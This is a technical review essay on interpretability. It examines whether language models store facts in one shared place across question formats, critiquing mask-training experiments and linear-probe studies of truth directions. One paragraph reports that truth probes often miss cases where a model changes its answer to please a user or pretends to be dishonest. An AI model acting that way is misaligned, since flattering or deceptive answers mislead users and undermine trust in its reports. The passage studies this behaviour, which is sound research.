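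The pattern of violations suggests that the second assumption is false. Facts that had emerged in one of the two multiple-choice formats co-emerged in formats other than the true/false check only 3–42% of the time. For facts that had emerged in a format where the model must produce the answer, the rate was 40–90%. Elhelo and colleagues say this is consistent with recognition formats requiring less knowledge of a fact. Completion had the lowest rate as a target, at 31.9%, compared with 72.3% for multiple choice. Completion's low rate may have little to do with storage, because "The capital of France is" can also continue with "a" or "located", which makes it hard for "Paris" to reach a probability of 0.6.

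Different thresholds can't explain all the violations. If one format were always harder than another, violations between them would go in only one direction, but a fair number go in each. At most 76% of the facts that had emerged in fill-in-the-blank co-emerged in open questions, and at most 84% of those that had emerged in open questions co-emerged in fill-in-the-blank.

Noise might account for these violations. The pretraining checkpoints are about 14,000 steps apart, and a fact that appears one checkpoint late counts as a violation just like a fact that never appears. Two equally good measures of the same knowledge will often cross a threshold at slightly different times. To find out how often, one could split the ten paraphrases of the open question into two groups of five and treat the groups as two formats. If they also violate the rule 20% of the time, noise alone could explain the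 violations between open questions and fill-in-the-blank.

A late fact could also reflect a skill that the model hasn't learned yet. *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It* (Jang, Kim and Lee, 2026) shows that two models can learn the same factual statements equally well but differ sharply in which other wordings retrieve those facts.

### Does the interaction depend on the scale?

The second piece of behavioral evidence is statistical. Elhelo and colleagues took the log-probability of the right answer for each paraphrase of fact $f$ in format $t$, and split it into parts:

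$$\text{log-probability} = \text{average} + F_f + T_t + I_{f,t} + \text{noise}$$

Here $F_f$ stands for how well the model knows the fact in general, $T_t$ for how easy the format is, and the noise is the variation between paraphrases. They argue that if the store is shared, these three terms should be enough and the interaction $I_{f,t}$ should be zero. The interaction differed significantly from zero at every checkpoint. In the final 7B model it explained 23% of the variance, compared with 35% for the fact, 3% for the format and 39% for the paraphrases.

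But a single strength can also produce an interaction, as noted in the first section, and whether it does can depend on the scale of measurement. In a single-store model, for example, the log-odds of a right answer might equal the strength of the fact minus the difficulty of the format. In the example below, the strong fact is four units stronger than the weak one, and the hard format is four units harder than the easy one.

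| | Easy format | Hard format |
|---|---|---|
| Weak fact: probability | 0.50 | 0.018 |
| Strong fact: probability | 0.98 | 0.50 |
| Difference in log-odds | 4 | 4 |
| Difference in log-probability | 0.7 | 3.3 |

There is a large interaction on the log-probability scale but none on the log-odds scale. It appears on the log-probability scale because the strong fact's probability in the easy format is already close to 1 and can hardly rise further.

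The correction for guessing can make this worse. It subtracts the chance level, rescales the result, adds 0.0000001 and takes the logarithm. A multiple-choice answer with a probability of 0.30 then scores about −2.7, while one at exactly 0.25 scores about −16, so a few facts near chance could contribute a lot of variance. The interaction still came to 41% without the correction, so the correction isn't its only source. But raw log-probabilities cover a much wider range in an open question, where the probability can fall almost to zero, than in a true/false check, where guessing already gives 0.5.

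So the test rejects a particular additive model, and many single-store models aren't additive on this scale. Looking for facts whose order reliably reverses between formats, as in the state-trace analysis of the first section, would be more informative because no rescaling can remove a reversal. The 230 facts with ten paraphrases each should be enough for a decent attempt.

### Training a mask

The behavioral results don't settle the question, so the answer depends mostly on experiments inside the model. Elhelo and colleagues ran these on OLMo-2-7B, OLMo-2-13B and Gemma-2-9B, and on Gemma-2-27B for two of the five relations. They dropped the completion format, which doesn't suit chat models, and added questions that use the fact as one of two steps. They kept only facts on which the model did well in every format.

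Their method adapts one from *Discovering Knowledge-Critical Subnetworks in Pretrained Language Models* (Bayazit, Foroutan and colleagues, 2023). It trains a mask, which is a list with one entry for each attention head and each MLP neuron, where 1 means "leave on" and 0 means "switch off". Every entry starts undecided, and training adjusts them all together for 2,500 steps while the model's weights stay fixed. Because the mask can switch off many components at once, it can also find components that can stand in for each other.

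For a target fact $f^*$ in a target format $t^*$, training minimizes

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{nec}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{suff}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{spec}} + \beta\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{spar}}$$

- **Necessity.** With the selected components off, the probability of the right answer should fall to chance: 0 for an open question, 0.25 for multiple choice and 0.5 for formats with two options. In the recognition formats, the probability of the wrong options also has to rise, so that the model gives a wrong answer instead of failing to answer.
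- **Sufficiency.** This is the placeholder test from the first section. When the researchers paste the selected components' saved activity into a run without "France", the right answer should become as probable as it was originally.
- **Specificity.** Switching the components off should not change the answers to other facts in the same format, or to the same fact in other formats. Pasting in their activity should not restore those answers either.
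- **Sparsity.** The mask should select as few components as possible.

For each fact, they trained one mask per format in random order, excluding any component already in an earlier mask, so the masks for one fact could not overlap. They trained on five paraphrases per format and evaluated on two others, and also held back a quarter of the other facts for evaluation.

For official languages in OLMo-2-7B, switching off a mask reduced accuracy on its target by 29–89%, depending on the format. Accuracy on the same fact in other formats, and on other facts in the same format, changed by at most 8%. The falls are relative to the starting accuracy. If a format has two options, guessing would reduce accuracy by only about half, so a 29% fall would be a bigger effect than it may seem. Pasting in the saved activity recovered 69–102% of the accuracy lost to the placeholder. Recovery can exceed 100%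 because the patched run can do slightly better than the original.

Results were similar in Gemma-2-27B, where accuracy fell by 10–93% on the target format and by at most 2% on the others. The one exception was official languages, where pasting in the components for fill-in-the-blank also recovered 45% of the lost accuracy on open questions, the most similar format.

### Which formats are hardest to isolate?

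To compare formats, Elhelo and colleagues give each mask an entanglement score, using accuracies corrected for guessing. The score is the average of three numbers: the share of accuracy on the target that remains, the average change in accuracy on other facts in the same format, and the average change in accuracy on the same fact in other formats. A perfect mask scores 0. Across fifteen combinations of model and relation, the average score was 0.21 for recognition formats and 0.11 for formats where the model produces the answer.

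The division into two kinds of format is less sharp than these averages suggest:

| Format | Entanglement |
|---|---|
| Two-step questions | 0.09 |
| Open question | 0.12 |
| Fill-in-the-blank | 0.13 |
| Multiple choice | 0.15 |
| Negative multiple choice | 0.24 |
| True/false check | 0.25 |

Ordinary multiple choice is closer to fill-in-the-blank than to the other recognition formats. The two formats with high scores are the ones that offer only two options. A high score also has more than one possible cause. A mask that harms nothing else but removes only 28% of the accuracy on its target scores 0.24, and a mask that removes all of it but does a lot of damage elsewhere can get the same score. Elhelo and colleagues attribute incomplete removal to sharing, since the penalty for harming other answers would discourage a mask from removing shared parts. That may be right, but two-option answers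 may also just be harder to disrupt.

### When the model reasons first

A language model can often recall more if it writes out its reasoning before answering, a method called chain of thought. Elhelo and colleagues suspected that this works partly by bringing in the components for other formats. If so, chain of thought should restore correct answers when the format's own components are turned off, and turning off the components for other formats should reduce accuracy more when the model uses chain of thought.

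Both predictions came true. On questions about which country a landmark is in, switching off a format's own mask in Gemma-2-9B reduced the accuracy of direct answers by 20–72%, but that of answers with reasoning by only 12–30%. Switching off the most damaging mask from another format, chosen separately for each fact, reduced the accuracy of direct answers by at most 8% and that of answers with reasoning by 11–31%.

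The rescue makes sense because once a model has written "The Louvre is in France" while reasoning about a multiple-choice question, it mostly just has to match words on the page. But this would help whether the damaged components stored the fact or only carried it to the answer, so we can't tell from the rescue which they did.

The extra damage from other masks is harder to interpret. The specificity loss trained the masks to spare direct answers in other formats, but nothing trained them to spare reasoning, so direct answers had an advantage. The model also has to produce up to 200 tokens of reasoning with parts of itself switched off, and one early mistake can spoil the rest. Testing random masks of the same size with reasoning would show how much of the damage would occur whichever parts were switched off.

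### A search that avoids whatever is shared

The masks show that some of a model's components matter for one fact in one format and for little else. Elhelo and colleagues conclude that models keep task-specific encodings "instead of drawing from a shared, task-invariant store", but this evidence does not rule out that models also draw on a shared store.

Suppose a few neurons supply the Paris fact to every format. Switching them off would harm all the formats, which the specificity loss penalizes, so a well-trained mask will leave them out if it can remove the fact from its own format another way. Important shared neurons could therefore exist without appearing in any of the masks. To show that nothing is shared, one has to look for shared parts and fail to find them. The obvious experiment is to change the sign of one requirement and train a mask that removes the fact in all formats while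 leaving other facts alone.

In an older study, Bayazit and colleagues trained masks in GPT-2 to remove small groups of facts, worded as plain statements like "A house is a building". The training did not penalize harm to other formats. In one experiment, they removed the weights behind the facts needed for 363 multiple-choice questions, then fine-tuned the model (trained it further) to answer such questions. Accuracy on these questions fell by 14.4, 4.0 and 3.6 percentage points under three types of fine-tuning. With random masks of the same size, it fell by 3.2 and 1.8 points under the first two types and rose by 2.4 under the third. Weights found through statements therefore seem to matter for multiple choice too.

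This evidence is suggestive at best. The model is the smallest GPT-2, the facts are common sense (such as what one finds at a swimming pool), and the fine-tuned model scored the options directly instead of naming a letter. Masking whole neurons, as Elhelo and colleagues do, lowered accuracy with only one of the three types of fine-tuning.

*Understanding Fact Recall in Language Models* (2025) offers some further support. It identifies parameters that respond strongly both to examples that state a fact and to examples that ask for it, and reports that training on a mixture of the two produces a larger and more centralized set of these shared parameters. The experiments use synthetic facts, but they illustrate that a search can find such parameters in a model that has learned facts in more than one form.

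### One store with many readers

A single store could pass all of these tests in a more specific way. One group of neurons could hold the link from France to Paris for every format. In multiple choice, a second group, called a reader, would compare the retrieved city with the options, using different neurons for different cities.

If researchers switch off only the multiple-choice reader's neurons for Paris, the model fails the multiple-choice question about France, so those neurons are necessary. They are also specific, because the model can still answer the open question, which uses a different reader, and the multiple-choice question about Japan, which uses the neurons for Tokyo. The Paris neurons can pass the sufficiency test as well, because the activity that researchers paste in comes from a run on the intact prompt, during which the common store had already supplied Paris. Researchers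 therefore can't tell from the patch whether the neurons hold the fact or only pass it on.

Elhelo and colleagues anticipate an objection of this kind. They reply that removing a format's reader would damage every fact in that format, and removing a common store would damage the fact in every format, while their masks do neither. They are right about the masks, which therefore can't consist of a general-purpose reader or the common store itself. But a mask could still consist of the small part of a reader that deals with Paris. Elhelo and colleagues add that a reader tied to one fact already encodes which fact it serves, so the distinction between storage and readout doesn't affect their conclusion.

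Whether the formats read from one common store or from separate stores determines whether the model has a single source of truth. If France moved its government to Lyon, an engineer could correct a common store once, and all the parts that read from it would pass on the new capital. With separate stores, the engineer would have to correct each one. A neuron that responds to "Paris" is not necessarily a common store of this fact, since it may represent the city without representing that it is the capital of France. The distinction may not matter much for other purposes, such as predicting whether damage found in one format will appear in another.

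Testing other questions with the same answer can help distinguish the two possibilities. If a mask for the capital of France in multiple choice also makes the model fail "In which city is the Louvre?" in multiple choice, the mask has probably disabled a reader for Paris. The check on other facts can't detect this for capitals, because those facts are also about capitals and hardly any two countries share one.

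Musicians are a better test because many of them play the guitar. A mask that targets one guitarist through "guitar" will also harm the model's answers about the others. This may be why instruments had the highest average entanglement of the five relations in Gemma-2-9B (0.25, compared with 0.15–0.17 for the others) and OLMo-2-13B (0.23, compared with 0.13–0.17). But instruments were no harder to isolate than the other relations in OLMo-2-7B, and they may differ from capitals in other ways.

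### Would two halves of one format look separate too?

The published experiment doesn't include a control that divides the paraphrases of the open question into two groups and trains one mask for each, with a penalty for harming the other group. If that search found clean masks for both groups, then finding them for the open question and multiple choice would be little evidence that the two formats rely on different parts. The published masks did carry over to unseen paraphrases of the same format, but they were trained to work on five paraphrases at once and to spare every other format. A fair comparison would train masks to separate groups of paraphrases within a format as strongly as it trains them to separate formats.

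An experiment on GPT-2 gives good reason to worry about the outcome. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) ran a search of this sort on a single task, predicting "Mary" and not "John" in a sentence where John gives something to Mary. They found one set of connections that could do the task, then searched again with a penalty for reusing any of them. Each set did the task perfectly on its own. Of the 2,351 connections in the two sets combined, only 96 were in both, an IoU of 4.1%, which is close to chance. Yet removing either set from the full model brought accuracy down to about 46%, slightly below guessing, although nearly all of the other set was still in place. So two almost disjoint sets can each be sufficient, and in a sense necessary, for the same task in the same format. The experiment did not include an equivalent of the specificity test on other facts, which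 is the hardest of the four requirements to meet.

Elhelo and colleagues have two replies to the suspicion that the masks are a product of the search. First, they tested the masks on paraphrases and facts that the search had not used. The results show that the masks aren't tailored to particular prompts, but the search could still have picked one of many sets of parts that all work on new prompts.

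Their other, more substantial reply was to retrain the masks without the rule that forbids reusing components. The new masks worked about as well and were still almost disjoint. For the same fact in different formats, the average IoU was 0.05 for neurons and 0.006 for attention heads, compared with 0.004 and nearly zero for random sets from the same layers. The exclusion rule therefore doesn't explain the low overlap. But the retraining kept the specificity loss, which discourages selecting any component that matters in two formats. Even so, an IoU of 0.05 means that about a tenth of the neurons in one mask also appear in another, if the masks are the same size.

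Whether 0.05 is low depends on how much two masks overlap when they are trained for the same fact in the same format from different random starts. Bayazit and colleagues made this comparison in GPT-2, and the result depended on the unit they masked. When they masked individual weights, masks for the same facts trained from different random starts had an average IoU of about 3.7%, while masks for different groups of facts trained from the same start had 3.6%. The overlap therefore could not be used to tell whether two masks removed the same knowledge. Removing the weights found from three starts together also did far more damage than removing those from one, so no single mask had captured all the weights that matter.

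When they masked whole neurons, the IoU across random starts was 34–44%, much higher than the 5% between formats. This counts in favor of Elhelo and colleagues, who also mask neurons. But the two figures come from different models and training objectives, and the GPT-2 masks were fairly large and harmed unrelated facts. The comparison needs to be repeated with the same models and losses as the format experiment.

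*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* reports that whole circuits also vary between searches, even under identical conditions, and that connections unique to one condition usually helped in the others too. As a check, the same procedure was run on small transformers trained to follow two rules that depended on different components, and it correctly detected the difference. The mask method would benefit from a similar check on two models, one known to hold each fact once and the other known to hold it twice.

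If the control did find separate masks for two halves of the open question, those masks wouldn't necessarily be artifacts. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports that circuits for variants of one task can have little overlap and can work poorly on each other's variants, and presents this as evidence that a model may handle examples of the same task in different ways. Knowledge might be divided by wording, or by the words near the answer, with formats differing only because their wordings differ. In that case Elhelo and colleagues would be right that there is no single store but wrong about what divides the knowledge.

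Elhelo and colleagues distinguish their claim from simple redundancy, which *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* (Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg) describes in two other models. Elhelo and colleagues say they have not counted how many sets of components encode a fact, and they propose doing so by repeating the search within one format, each time excluding the components already found.

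As of early October 2026, nobody seems to have published that search, a replication or a reply. A full set of masks takes about five GPU-hours per fact, so most research groups could run a small version. Starting from the masks that Elhelo and colleagues have already trained for pairs of formats would take even less compute. The penalty used to train each of those masks protects only one other format. If a multiple-choice mask trained to spare the open question also spares fill-in-the-blank, which the penalty did not protect, then the penalty alone does not explain the separation.

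## Can one linear readout recover the same information in both formats?

Circuits and masks compare the components behind two answers. But different components can write the same information into the hidden state, as in the model with two copies of the Paris fact. The common-readout standard requires only that one linear probe work on both answers, regardless of which components wrote the information.

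A researcher can test this for formats A and B by recording hidden states for many facts in each format, at the same layer and at a comparable token, such as the last one. The researcher trains a linear probe on A and tests it on B without further training. A second probe, trained on B and tested on other B prompts, shows how well a linear probe can do on that format. Without this comparison, a poor result from the first probe is hard to interpret, because B's hidden states may not encode the information linearly. The facts in the B test should also differ from those in training, or the probe could succeed by learning that anything about Paris and France was true.

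A linear probe is a direction $w$, and its score for a hidden state $h$ is the dot product $w \cdot h$. Most of the studies below measure success by the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen true item scores higher than a randomly chosen false one. An AUROC near 0 means the probe's scores are informative but rank nearly every pair backwards.

### Which answer, or whether it is right

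Researchers can train a probe on at least two variables. One is which answer the hidden state represents, such as Paris, Rome or Tokyo. Another is whether the model represents a statement as true. "Paris is the capital of France" and "Tokyo is the capital of Japan" involve different answers, but both are true.

Nearly all the work on probe transfer concerns truth, and a truth probe that works in two formats doesn't show that both draw on the same stored Paris fact. A model with a separate copy of every fact for each format could check a statement against the matching copy and record the result in one common coordinate. A probe could also fail to transfer even though the model has a single store, if the model records the result in a different coordinate for each format. Truth probes mostly measure the decision step in the route from fact to answer described in the first section, while answer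 probes are closer to measuring retrieval.

A true/false prompt already contains a city, so an answer probe that learned to recognize "Paris" from open questions might just detect the word in the prompt. False statements avoid this problem. If the probe decodes "Paris" at the end of "Lyon is the capital of France", it has found the capital that the model retrieved, because "Paris" isn't in the prompt.

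Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, distinguish the truth of a statement in the prompt from the correctness of the model's own output. An open question contains no statement to label true or false, so researchers usually wait for the model's answer and label the hidden state by whether that answer was right. But a model that confidently answers "Sydney" when asked for the capital of Australia may well represent its wrong answer as true. A probe trained on such labels may learn to detect something like confidence.

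### A shared variable that the probe misses

Suppose a hidden state has only three coordinates. Both formats use the first coordinate, only A uses the second, and only B uses the third. Truth, $t$, is +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and appears with size 1 in the shared coordinate and size 3 in the private one:

$$h_A = (t,\ 3t,\ 0) + \text{noise} \qquad\qquad h_B = (t,\ 0,\ 3t) + \text{noise}$$

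The noise is independent in each coordinate and has a standard deviation of 1. A simple way to train a probe is to subtract the average hidden state for false statements from the average for true ones. Apart from scale, this gives $w_A = (1,3,0)$ and $w_B = (1,0,3)$. The cosine of the angle between them is 1/10, on a scale where 1 means identical directions and 0 means perpendicular ones.

When A's probe scores a hidden state from B, its large second weight picks up only noise:

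$$w_A \cdot h_B = t + \text{noise with standard deviation } \sqrt{1^2 + 3^2} \approx 3.2$$

The average scores for true and false statements differ by 2, so the AUROC is $\Phi\big(2/(\sqrt{2}\cdot\sqrt{10})\big) \approx 0.67$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The same calculation gives the other entries below.

| Probe | Direction | AUROC on A | AUROC on B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on A | (1, 3, 0) | above 0.9999 | 0.67 |
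| Trained on B | (1, 0, 3) | 0.67 | above 0.9999 |
| Shared coordinate only | (1, 0, 0) | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Trained on both | (2, 3, 3) | 0.9995 | 0.9995 |
| Trained on both, shared coordinate deleted | (0, 3, 3) | 0.9987 | 0.9987 |

The two formats share a coordinate by construction, and a probe that used only that coordinate would reach 0.92 in both. Training on A gives it little weight because the private coordinate is three times as strong. A researcher who saw only the cosine of 0.1 and the drop to 0.67 could wrongly conclude that the two formats represent truth separately.

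A probe trained on both formats is nearly perfect, even after the shared coordinate is removed, because it can add the two private coordinates together. Its success therefore doesn't prove that the formats share information, and they may still share it when the cosine is low.

Training the probe on several formats and testing it on an unseen one is more informative. If each format has its own private coordinate, the probe's weight on any one of them shrinks as the number of training formats grows, while its weight on the shared coordinate stays the same. In this example, the AUROC on a new format rises from 0.67 after training on one format to 0.81 after six and 0.90 after forty. Without the shared coordinate, it stays at 0.5 regardless of the number of training formats.

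### Are truth directions orthogonal?

Marks and Tegmark's *The Geometry of Truth* (2023) reported that a linear probe can separate true from false statements inside a language model. Researchers have since argued about whether one such "truth direction" works everywhere.

Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, argue that a linear probe trained to detect correct answers on one task generally doesn't work on others. Three fairly small models answered questions from seven datasets, including trivia, questions about a passage, biology questions and arithmetic word problems, and another language model judged the answers. For each dataset, the researchers trained a probe to tell right answers from wrong ones using the hidden state at the end of each answer. The probes transferred among the trivia datasets but mostly failed to transfer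 elsewhere. In Qwen 2.5 7B, most pairs of probes had a cosine similarity below 0.5, while the probes for two trivia datasets had one above 0.7. Probes with a lower cosine similarity tended to transfer less well, though the relation was loose ($r = 0.59$).

"Orthogonal" is too strong a word for cosines up to 0.5, since two random directions in this model's 3,584-dimensional space usually have a cosine of about 0.02 in absolute value. In the example above, even a cosine of 0.1 was compatible with a shared variable.

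The same example raises doubts about their other arguments:

- A probe trained on all seven datasets did about as well as the sum of seven separately trained probes, which they take as confirmation that the directions are nearly orthogonal. In the example, the sum of $(1,3,0)$ and $(1,0,3)$ points in exactly the same direction as the pooled probe, and the formats still share a coordinate.
- No weighted sum of six probes could match the seventh dataset's own probe. A weighted sum of six probes would also fall short in the example, reaching only 0.81, because it lacks the seventh format's private coordinate. So the result is good evidence that something is private to each task, but it leaves open whether something else is shared.
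- When they forced each probe to use few coordinates, most pairs had less than 15% of their coordinates in common. But if several coordinates carry the same information, this kind of training tends to keep one and drop the rest, and two probes may keep different ones. This is the redundancy problem again, with coordinates in place of neurons.

Their held-out test is more informative. Probes trained on six datasets did substantially worse on the seventh than a probe trained on that dataset, but some of what they learned transferred. With the default threshold, they labeled 52% of right answers and 34% of wrong ones as right on average, whereas a probe that had learned nothing transferable would label both as right equally often. Six datasets may be too few for good transfer. As Poulis and colleagues note, Liu and colleagues found in 2024 that transfer improved when they trained on more than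 40 datasets.

In the same month, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, came to nearly the opposite conclusion. They trained probes only on simple statements, such as "Thallium has the symbol Tl", and report that the probes generalize effectively to question answering in Llama-3.1-8B. They tested this on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, where the probes classified answer letters as right or wrong, and on TriviaQA, where the probes classified answers that the model had written.

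But they count a transfer as successful if the AUROC is above 0.5, which is a low bar. Their experiment using a probe to filter the model's trivia answers gives a better idea of the size of the effect. The model got 55.3% of the answers right. The probe accepted 80.3% of all the answers, and 64.1% of those were right, so it accepted about 93% of the right answers and 65% of the wrong ones, a gap of 28 percentage points. The corresponding gap for Azizian and colleagues was 18 points. This comparison is rough because the models, datasets and thresholds differ, but the results look much closer than the conclusions drawn from them.

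Within-format performance is also not always a ceiling. In Bao and colleagues' tests on MMLU, probes trained on MMLU itself generally did worse than probes trained on statements. A likely reason is that a model of this size knows whether most of the simple statements are true but doesn't know the answers to many exam questions, so the labels "right" and "wrong" on those questions often correspond to nothing in its hidden states. A comparison of formats should therefore use facts that the model knows in both.

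Neither study tests the same fact in two formats. Switching from chemical symbols to trivia changes the subject and difficulty as well as the format, and any of these changes could reduce transfer.

### The same statement, with and without a question

Poulis and colleagues come closer to testing format because they keep the facts fixed. They gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct statements such as "The city of Paris is in France", either alone or after the question "Is the following correct?" They trained a probe for each version at every layer.

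For simple factual statements, the probe for bare statements and the probe for statements with a question were almost perpendicular. Probes for differently worded questions were closely aligned with one another, so whether the prompt asks the model to judge the statement seems to matter more than how it asks. The AUROC of the bare-statement probes dropped sharply on the version with a question, but for simple statements and their negations it did so only at certain layers. For harder statements, such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany" followed by a list of five, the cosine between the two probes was higher in the last layers, yet transfer was consistently poor. So neither a low cosine nor a higher one seems to predict transfer reliably.

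The choice of layer mattered just as much. From layer 4 onward, a probe trained on simple statements was nearly perfect on other simple statements. But from layer 4 to layer 10, its AUROC was close to 0 on negated statements such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia", meaning it almost always scored false statements above true ones. It started to work on both kinds of statement only in the middle layers.

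The early probe may be detecting whether the city and the country are associated, which is the familiarity shortcut from the first section. Paris and France are also associated in "The city of Paris is not in France", although that statement is false. A probe that detects familiarity would transfer very well between any two formats that state facts positively, and a researcher could easily mistake this transfer for evidence of a shared representation of truth. Testing the probe on negated statements exposes the mistake, much as negative multiple-choice questions do for answers.

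The choice of layer may explain part of the disagreement between studies. Poulis and colleagues measured how much of the truth-related variation depends on whether the sentence is negated. At layer 7, about 38% depended on negation and 10% did not. At layer 12, the two shares were about 33% each, and in later layers the share that doesn't depend on negation was larger. Bao and colleagues probed layer 12 of the base version of this 8B model. Their probes carried over from plain to negated statements on four of six topics, compared with none in Llama-2-7B and all six in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. They attribute the differences to how capable each model is. That may be right, but a slightly later layer might also have given a better result in the 8B model.

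### General directions, or sums of specific ones?

A compromise is that a model has truth directions at every level of generality. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) defends this view with experiments mainly on Llama-3.3-70B. The probes were trained on five kinds of statement, whose truth depended on definitions, empirical facts, logic, a work of fiction, or ethics. A probe trained on any one kind worked well on the others. But the probes had an AUROC of only about 0.55 when the model changed its answer to please a user, and when the prompt told it to pretend to be dishonest. The fine-tuning that turns a base model into a chat model partly explains the poor result on answers that please the user. Probes trained on four of the five kinds of statement scored 0.74 on these answers in the 70B base model but only 0.62 in the chat version.

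A probe trained on all the domains together did well on every one. This doesn't confirm that general truth directions exist, although Ying and colleagues say it does, for the reason shown in the last row of the table above. They concede this in their discussion, where they suggest that the general directions may be sums of specific ones.

The researchers do have somewhat better evidence than a single pooled probe. After finding one direction that worked in every domain, they removed it from the hidden states and trained again. By repeating this, they found five such directions, all perpendicular to one another. In the example without the shared coordinate, this would fail at the second step, because once $(0,1,1)$ is removed, any direction that ranks A's statements correctly ranks B's backwards. But if each domain had several private coordinates, adding them up in different ways could also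 give several general directions, and the researchers did find four directions specific to each domain. Testing each general direction on a domain left out of its training would help decide between the two explanations.

Ying and colleagues also propose a better measure of similarity than the ordinary cosine:

$$\cos_\Sigma(w_A, w_B) = \frac{w_A^\top \Sigma\, w_B}{\sqrt{w_A^\top \Sigma\, w_A}\ \sqrt{w_B^\top \Sigma\, w_B}}$$

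Here $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the hidden states in the test domain. It gives little weight to directions in which those states hardly vary, which account for thousands of the 8,192 dimensions. The new measure explained 98% of the variance in AUROC between domains, compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine.

This is impressive as a prediction but less so as an explanation. The formula is just the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data. If the test domain's own probe is nearly perfect, its scores are a close substitute for the true labels, so a probe whose scores correlate with them must do well. The measure is therefore close to being another way of stating how well the probe transfers. (In the example it comes to 0.32, which is higher than 0.1 but still low for two formats that share a variable.)

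### Readable information that the model may not use

Even a perfect common readout would leave the basic limit of any probe, which is that the model may not use the information it reads. (Whether a state that guides nothing could count as a belief is a separate question.)

Ying and colleagues tested this for truth directions by adding them to the output of an MLP layer in Llama-8B as it processed 1,024 factual questions. They measured the log-probability of the right answer minus that of a wrong answer of the same type. Directions specific to one domain raised this difference by 0.05 on average, while the general direction, which was best for reading truth across domains, lowered it by 0.07. Both effects are small, since a change of 0.05 multiplies the ratio of the two probabilities by only about 1.05.

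*Causality ≠ Invariance* (Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson, 2026) found a wider gap. Each prompt showed several examples of a relation, such as "hot" with "cold" and "big" with "small", and the model had to work out the relation and apply it to a new word. The prompts covered seven relations, including antonyms, categories and past tenses, in three formats: open prompts in English, open prompts in another language, and multiple choice. Opiełka and colleagues tested four models with 7 to 72 billion parameters and ranked each model's attention heads in two ways.

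The first ranking ordered heads by how much each head affects the answer. Opiełka and colleagues scrambled the examples so that no relation connected them, pasted in the head's average output from intact prompts, and recorded how much the probability of the right answer rose. Researchers call the sum of the top heads' outputs a function vector. The second ranking ordered heads by how consistently each head encodes the relation. A head scored high if its outputs were more alike for prompts with the same relation than for prompts with different ones, regardless of format. They call the sum of the top heads' outputs in this ranking a concept vector.

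The two rankings shared almost no heads near the top. The last column below uses the formula for chance overlap from the section on shared parts.

| Model | Shared heads in the top 20 | Shared heads in the top 100 | Expected by chance in the top 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1 | 28 | 10 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0 | 6 | 2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 4 | 39 | 13 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 1 | 13 | 2 |

The overlap in the top 100 is three to seven times what chance would give, partly because both kinds of head lie in similar layers. This overlap doesn't weaken the finding much, because only a few heads measurably affect the answer, and those are at the top of the list. The researchers also tried a different method, pasting outputs from one format into another, and again found some of the same driving heads and none of the encoding heads.

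The two kinds of vector had different effects when the researchers added them to a prompt. In one test, the prompt mixed examples of antonyms with examples of translation into French, and the query was "salty". With no vector added, Llama 3.1 70B gave the antonym "sweet" a probability of only 2%.

| Format the vector came from | Effect of the function vector | Effect of the concept vector |
|---|---|---|
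| Open, English | "sweet" up 56 points | "sweet" up 49 points |
| Open, French | beginnings of French words up, the first by 31 points | "sweet" up 54 points |
| Multiple choice | an opening bracket up 53 points | "sweet" up 35 points |

The function vector from multiple choice made the model start writing a lettered option, so it evidently carried the format as well as the relation. The concept vector had nearly the same effect whichever format it came from, which also shows that the information in the encoding heads can affect the model's output. But adding a concept vector did almost nothing unless the prompt already contained some example antonyms. Opiełka and colleagues leave open whether the encoding heads detect a relation that the driving heads then carry out, or are just a backup.

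They also found that function vectors for the same relation from open prompts and multiple choice were nearly perpendicular to each other. They argue that a shared representation of the relation should produce a positive cosine, so the driving heads don't have one in linear form. But the worked example shows that the cosine can be close to zero even when the vectors share a component, if their format-specific components are much larger. Their method of ranking the encoding heads has the same weakness, because it compares whole outputs. A driving head whose output is mostly about format could still carry the relation in a small component that a probe would find. Ruling this out would require training a probe on the driving heads' outputs in one format and testing it on another.

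It is also unclear how far the result applies to stored facts. The model works out a relation like "give the opposite" from the examples in the prompt and applies it to the next word. The counterpart in the Paris example is "capital of", not Paris itself. So the driving heads may represent the request differently in each format while the retrieved fact has the same form in both.

### Does the gap appear elsewhere?

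Shih, Winnicki and Cao (2026), in *How Do Language Models Choose Between Context and Memory?*, provide a check with a different variable, how authoritative a claim sounds. They gave models a false claim, worded either with authority ("The grass is definitely purple") or without it ("There is an unverified rumor that the grass is purple"), and then asked for the color of grass. Models followed the claim more often when it sounded authoritative. The researchers found an authority direction by comparing the two wordings in prompts where the claim was true.

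In one experiment, an authority direction learned from facts about states separated authoritative from unauthoritative wording almost perfectly in prompts about countries, and a direction learned from countries did the same for states, with AUROCs of at least 0.995. To test whether the model used these directions, the researchers swapped the hidden state's component along each direction between authoritative and unauthoritative prompts. Across 28 layers, the swaps shifted the model's choices by at most 0.014 and 0.038, compared with 0.454 and 0.492 for changing the wording itself.

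However, this experiment changed only one layer at a time, and single-layer exchanges had a smaller effect on the color questions too. When the researchers made the exchange at eight layers in a row, using a direction learned from color questions, it closed 68% of the gap between the two wordings in Qwen2.5-7B, 56% in a Llama model and 30% in an OLMo model. A value of 100% means that the gap disappears, and 200% means that it is fully reversed. So these models do seem to use authority directions within a task.

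With the eight-layer method, directions from another task still had some effect, though less than directions from the same task. On questions about what objects are made of, the same-task direction closed 57% of the gap, the color direction 9%, and the best control direction 4%. On color questions, the color direction closed 74% and the materials direction 21%. The near-zero effects for states and countries may therefore understate what a transferred direction can do, since Shih and colleagues have not yet tried repeated exchanges for states and countries.

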